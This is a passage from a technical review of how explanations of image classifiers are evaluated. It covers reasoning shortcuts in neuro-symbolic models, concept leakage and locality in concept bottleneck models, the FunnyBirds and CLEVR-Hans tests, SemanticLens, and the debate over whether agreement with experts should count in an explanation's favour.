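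Planted errors are better established as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to make them more careful. Adebayo and colleagues built cues into their classifiers, and Bogani and colleagues made sure that two of every ten answers were wrong. For facades, a researcher could add a false serliana to some explanations and remove a real one from others, then record how many of the changes historians notice. Neither experiment tested whether people check more carefully when they know that errors have been planted. Telling them may also have a side effect, because the warning in the dog-breed study lowered some ratings of the classifier that was not faulty.

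Using several reviewers should catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of three reviewers independently rejects a third of the false parts and 5% of the real ones, roughly the rates at which people changed bird features. If one objection is enough to reject a part, the group would reject about 70% of the false parts and about 14% of the real ones. If two objections are required, it would reject less than 1% of the real parts but only about 26% of the false ones, fewer than a single reviewer would.

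These calculations assume that reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if a shadow makes a rounded arch look pointed to everyone. To create an answer key, Bogani and colleagues had two people label the bird features and settle disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure whether the second person caught errors the first had missed. A trial with historians could measure this by recording each person's verdict before any discussion.

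## Theory and tests with a known right answer

Human reviewers miss many wrong explanations, so researchers have developed checks that don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. Some researchers work out mathematically which errors a comparison with expert knowledge cannot detect. Others build their own test images, so they know exactly what the images contain. Both approaches show how a classifier can agree with an expert graph for the wrong reasons.

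### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic classifiers combine a neural network, which detects named concepts in an image, with logical rules that derive the answer from those concepts. They are often trained on images labelled only with the right answer, in the hope that the rules will force the network to learn what each concept means. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can predict the training answers as well as possible while its concepts mean something other than their names. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

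Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, so its driving does not reveal the error. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will ignore pedestrians too.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explanations are also wrong. The car's explanation would be that it stopped for a red light, even though there was only a pedestrian on the road. The paper adds that people are likely to overlook this error because the name of a symbol in an ordinary logic program does match its meaning.

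The 2023 paper gives a formula for the number of ways to assign meanings to the concepts without making any answer wrong:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\Bigr\}$$

Each $g$ is a combination of concepts actually in an image, $\alpha$ is a rule for relabelling them, and $\beta_K$ is the answer that follows from the concepts under the expert knowledge $K$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ adds one to the count if the relabelled concepts always lead to the right answer. The count includes the correct labelling, so any total above one means shortcuts exist. The formula assumes that the image fully determines the concepts and that the concepts fully determine the answer.

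More training data does not always prevent shortcuts. In one experiment, three neuro-symbolic methods were trained to read handwritten digits given only the sums of pairs. The training data included every possible pair, but between 83% and 100% of the models that were nearly perfect at addition had learned a shortcut. Using the same network to read each digit separately eliminated the shortcuts.

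They returned when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each pair had either two even digits or two odd ones, so a model could mistake a 4 and an 8 for a 5 and a 7 and still get 12. The three methods scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which take both missed and false detections into account.)

Marconato and colleagues found the same problem in real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. A model trained on the actions alone scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Anyone who chose between the two models by action score would pick the one with the less reliable explanations.

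### Relabelling the MonuMAI parts

Checking against the MonuMAI graph would not reveal a similar error, because the graph links both pointed and ogee arches only to Gothic. Suppose EXPLANet's detector labelled every pointed arch as an ogee arch and vice versa. The second stage would learn from the swapped labels and predict the same styles as before. Both labels would still count towards Gothic, so neither the accuracy nor SHAP GED would change.

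The same is true of any parts with identical links. The fourteen parts form five groups:

| Styles linked by the experts | Parts | Ways to assign the names |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | Horseshoe, lobed and flat arches | 6 |
| Gothic | Pointed, ogee and trefoil arches | 6 |
| Renaissance | Triangular pediment, segmental pediment, serliana | 6 |
| Renaissance and Baroque | Porthole, lintelled doorway, rounded arch | 6 |
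| Baroque | Broken pediment, Solomonic column | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives $6 \times 6 \times 6 \times 6 \times 2 = 2{,}592$ ways to name the parts. All of them pass the comparison with the graph, but only one is correct. In the Greybox version of the graph, the pinnacle is a fourth purely Gothic part, which raises the total to 10,368.

These figures count only labellings that use each name once. The network in the driving example could also merge two concepts by reporting a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, and a facade detector could report all three Gothic arches as "pointed arch". If the parts in a group can share names, about 2.1 million labellings use only links that the experts accept.

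*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning that concepts can trade places without breaking any rule. Parts with identical links are symmetrical. Adding knowledge can break the symmetry. If the experts added Mudejar as a fifth style and linked it to lobed arches but to no other part, a detector could no longer swap lobed and horseshoe arches unnoticed. The number of labellings would fall from 2,592 to 864.

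The comparison rules out most random errors. Fourteen names can be assigned to fourteen parts in about 87 billion ways, and only about one in 34 million of these passes. But detectors tend to confuse parts that look alike, and some of the most similar parts, such as triangular and segmental pediments, are in the same group. Confusing those two would not produce a mismatch with the graph, though confusing parts from different groups, such as flat arches and lintelled doorways, could.

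A complete swap is unlikely in MonuMAI, because the detectors learn from boxes that experts have labelled. The 2,592 labellings measure how much the graph comparison can miss, not how often detectors make such errors. Expert labels also make a swap easy to detect, since a detector that had swapped two types of arch would get almost every one of them wrong on labelled test photographs. An art historian could also notice the swap from a single facade with a clear pointed arch labelled "ogee arch".

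Datasets without part labels may need only a few such labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares new images with labelled examples of each concept. With one example per concept, the method raised a neuro-symbolic model's digit score from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd pairs. But how the model uses the labels matters. When Marconato and colleagues added concept labels to the training of the same type of model, its digit score stayed near zero until they combined the labels with other measures.

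### Hidden information in concept scores

Concept bottleneck models, the type that Bogani and colleagues tested, learn from labelled concepts as well as labelled classes, so they are less likely to swap names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the prediction as $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $g$ predicts the concepts and $f$ predicts the class from the concepts alone. EXPLANet and Greybox have the same basic structure.

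There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts, as in Greybox. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the predictions of a trained $g$, as in EXPLANet without SHAP-Backprop. In joint training, both stages together minimise the sum of the class error and a weighted concept error.

Joint training encourages the first stage to pass on more information than the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 36,369 X-rays from an osteoarthritis study. The models graded the disease's severity from ten concepts that radiologists consider relevant. The researchers then trained models with only one of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the grade from that concept's true value, without an image. The table shows the typical error in the grade (root mean square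 error).

| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model was almost as accurate as with all ten, and more accurate than any prediction based only on that concept's true value could be. Its concept score must therefore have contained other information about the grade. This is possible because the score can be any number, whereas the concept usually has only a few values. For example, a model could use scores of 0.91 and 0.93 to distinguish two grades, though both mean that bone spurs are present.

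The resulting explanation would cite bone spurs, which a medical expert would accept as a sign of arthritis. An expert graph would contain the same link, so neither check would reveal that the grade depended on something else hidden in the score.

The sequential and independent models did about as well as the true values allow, so EXPLANet and Greybox, whose detectors normally finish training without using the style labels, are less prone to this fault. Greybox's ones and zeros also leave little room for extra information, unlike EXPLANet's exact totals.

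Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object more generally that a score that predicts a concept well may still contain information about other things. For example, an accurate confidence score for pointed arches could still vary with the colour of the stone. They propose an extra training penalty that pushes each score to keep only the information relevant to its concept.

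### Concepts predicted from the wrong region

A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. When Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for individual bird concepts, those for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. But they acknowledge that heatmap methods may not suit these models, so the heatmaps, rather than the models, could be wrong.

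Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the models directly by changing the images. Their first test searches for the change outside a concept's region that most affects its score, then averages the effect over all $k$ concepts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \bigl|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\bigr|$$

In this formula, $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ in the original image $x$, and $x'$ is any image identical to $x$ inside the concept's region. A result of zero means the rest of the image has no effect on the score, and a result of one means changes there can completely reverse it.

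The first test used simple artificial images in which each position held either a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gave no information about the others, so using other positions could not help a model identify it. All the models identified the shapes perfectly, but the result was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for the deepest ones.

This is a worst case, because the search can produce images unlike any a model would receive in practice. A second, more realistic test covers up either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept and measures the average change in the concept's score. The table gives the results for a standard concept bottleneck model.

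| Images | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The model depended mainly on the right region with the artificial shapes, but with birds, covering the relevant part made hardly more difference than covering an unrelated one. In one example, Raman and colleagues blacked out a bird's tail and the model still predicted the tail's colour. They conclude that the model inferred the colour from the body or head.

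The bird labels probably encourage this. Margeloiu and colleagues note that every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a model can get the tail colour right by recognising the species from its head. MonuMAI's annotators marked each facade separately, so this shortcut is less useful to its detectors. But a detector could still learn that pointed arches are likely on a facade with pinnacles.

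Raman and colleagues support this concern with a theorem showing that a model can predict a concept accurately without using the concept's own region if other concepts are strong enough evidence for it. They also found that concept scores became more stable when the training images included more combinations of concepts. Facades of mixed style, though awkward to label with a single style, could therefore be especially useful for training a part detector.

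Newer versions of concept bottleneck models did not solve the problem with birds. Covering any region changed their scores less, but the gap between relevant and unrelated regions remained tiny. In the most stable version, covering relevant regions changed scores by 0.008, compared with 0.007 for unrelated regions. This stability is not an advantage, because the score for a part should change when that part is covered.

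### Removing parts from artificial birds

Covering part of a photograph creates an unnatural image, and a model may react to the black patch instead of the missing part. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by generating pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each species has its own combination of designs for these parts. The software can draw the same bird again without its beak.

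The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so such pictures are not new to the models. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of them equal probability. A person who knew the species well classified 97.4% of the 500 test pictures correctly, so the task is solvable.

The researchers removed one part at a time and measured how much the score for the species fell. They then compared the ranking of these falls with the ranking of the parts in the explanation:

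$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

For each of the $N$ test pictures, $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means the explanations always ranked the parts correctly, 0.5 means no relationship on average, and 0 means the explanations always ranked the parts in reverse. Measuring faithfulness this way doesn't require an expert to say which parts should matter.

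Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods, and all were weak on this measure. Many could identify the important areas but not how important each was.

FunnyBirds also examined ProtoPNet, whose matches in HIVE had not agreed with people's sense of similarity. Of 1,000 matches between a test picture and a training picture, only 510 involved the same part of the bird in both patches. Of the patches from test pictures, 26.3% did not touch any of the five parts. FunnyBirds made it possible to count these errors automatically.

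Removing one part at a time treats the parts as if the classifier processed them separately, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species. Removing either one alone might change nothing, so both would seem unimportant. Shapley values would account for this by considering every combination of parts. With five parts, the software would need to draw only 32 versions of each bird.

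A similar set of artificial facades could test EXPLANet and Greybox all the way from the image to the predicted style. Editing the list of parts and rerunning the second stage skips the detector. Removing a drawn broken pediment might also lower the detector's confidence in a nearby arch, for example, and only the test with artificial facades would reveal this. However, drawn buildings would lack the shadows, damage and odd camera angles of real photographs.

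### A planted confound

FunnyBirds tests explanations of ordinary classifiers, while CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of simple objects, is designed to mislead the classifier with a planted confound, or spurious cue. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), by Stammer and colleagues, introduced the dataset. The name CLEVR-Hans refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

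The researchers found that neuro-symbolic classifiers could also rely on the wrong features. They argue that heatmaps are not enough to correct errors about concepts, such as using a cube's colour instead of its shape. Their method lets a person give feedback as a rule about concepts, such as "do not use colour for this class", which can apply to many images at once. The plant biologist in Schramowski and colleagues' study also gave a general rule, but hers concerned a region of the image.

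Marconato and colleagues point out that this error differs from a reasoning shortcut, because it can occur even when the network has learned the concepts correctly. A facade classifier would make this error if its detector recognised portholes perfectly but its second stage counted them as evidence for Gothic, because many Gothic facades in the training set happened to have them. Checking against the expert graph would reveal the error, since the graph does not link portholes to Gothic. That check would miss the swapped arches, but part annotations would reveal them. Both checks could miss a confound that the graph does not name, such as grey stone.

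### Comparing a network's components with clinical features

Looking inside the network is one way to find features that are missing from the list. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to name what each component responds to. It collects the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly and passes them to a second model, which represents pictures and text in the same way. It then averages these representations to describe the neuron, and can compare the result with any phrase.

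For each neuron $k$, the method calculates its similarity to the closest concept on a list:

$$a_k = \max_{v}\bigl\{s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)\bigr\}$$

The neuron's description is $\vartheta_k$, each $v$ represents a concept on the list, and $s$ measures similarity. Subtracting the similarity to a neutral description, $\vartheta_0$, removes what all descriptions share. The researchers make separate lists of valid and spurious concepts, so each neuron gets two scores. A separate calculation estimates how much the neuron contributes to each class.

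They used the method on a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Their valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to assess a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. A single photograph can't show how a lesion has changed, so they replaced evolution with "crusty surface". The network had neurons for several expected features, such as a blue-white veil and irregular streaks.

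The network also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" class, and rulers contributed slightly more to melanoma. A comparison limited to the expected features would have missed all three and could have suggested that the network reasoned like a dermatologist.

The researchers first tried to correct the network by removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one of its last layers because they represented unwanted features. This slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images, but adding a red tint still reduced accuracy by more than 20% for images without melanoma. Other neurons that the method had not identified as a problem must have carried some of the same information. The network became much less sensitive to plasters, rulers and red tints only after the researchers retrained it on images with these features added.

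The method is practical for large networks because no one has to examine every neuron, but its descriptions depend on the second model. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so one description may not fit them. For MonuMAI, researchers could use the method to search a detector for neurons that respond to blue sky or grey stone. They would then have to change the sky or the stone in test photographs to find out whether it affects the predicted style.

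### Should expert agreement count in an explanation's favour?

Given these failures, some researchers think expert agreement should not be used to measure explanation quality at all. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls using it this way the "pitfall of plausibility". An expert's knowledge is independent of the model, so comparing an explanation with it gives no information about how the model works. An image filter that only traces outlines can produce a convincing picture of a bird without using the classifier.

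The comparison can also penalise a faithful explanation, as with the rabbit and the carrot. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the medical example of a classifier that identifies sick patients from patient information in the background of a scan. An explanation that highlights this information would match a doctor's outline of the tumour very poorly.

Rewarding explanations for agreeing with experts risks deceiving users, even if no one intends to. According to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct. A developer who optimises for plausibility would therefore be optimising for persuasion. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can make users believe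 that a model follows reasoning it does not use.

Other researchers still include expert agreement among the qualities of a good explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, says that explanations are easier to accept and interpret when they match human expectations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a requirement for understanding an explanation. But people can understand an explanation without agreeing with it, as when an art historian understands "Gothic because the stone is grey" but rejects it as a reason.

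A better defence is that disagreement can reveal errors. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites an argument by Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable explanation may point to a fault in either the model or the explanation method. When the explanation is checked against an expert graph, the fault may also be in the graph, as with EXPLANet's flat arches. The red-skin neurons were useful because they did not match what a dermatologist would expect.

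The two sides are partly answering different questions. When researchers are choosing between two explanation methods for the same classifier, the classifier's reasoning doesn't change, so the method that agrees more with experts is not necessarily more accurate. The experts' view is relevant when researchers already have a faithful explanation and want to know whether the classifier reasons well. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports a similar argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

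Checking an explanation against expert knowledge is therefore more useful after testing its faithfulness than instead of testing it. Greybox's regression weights are exact, so a mismatch with the graph must come from the regression or the graph. For EXPLANet, researchers would first need to rule out errors in the estimated Shapley values.
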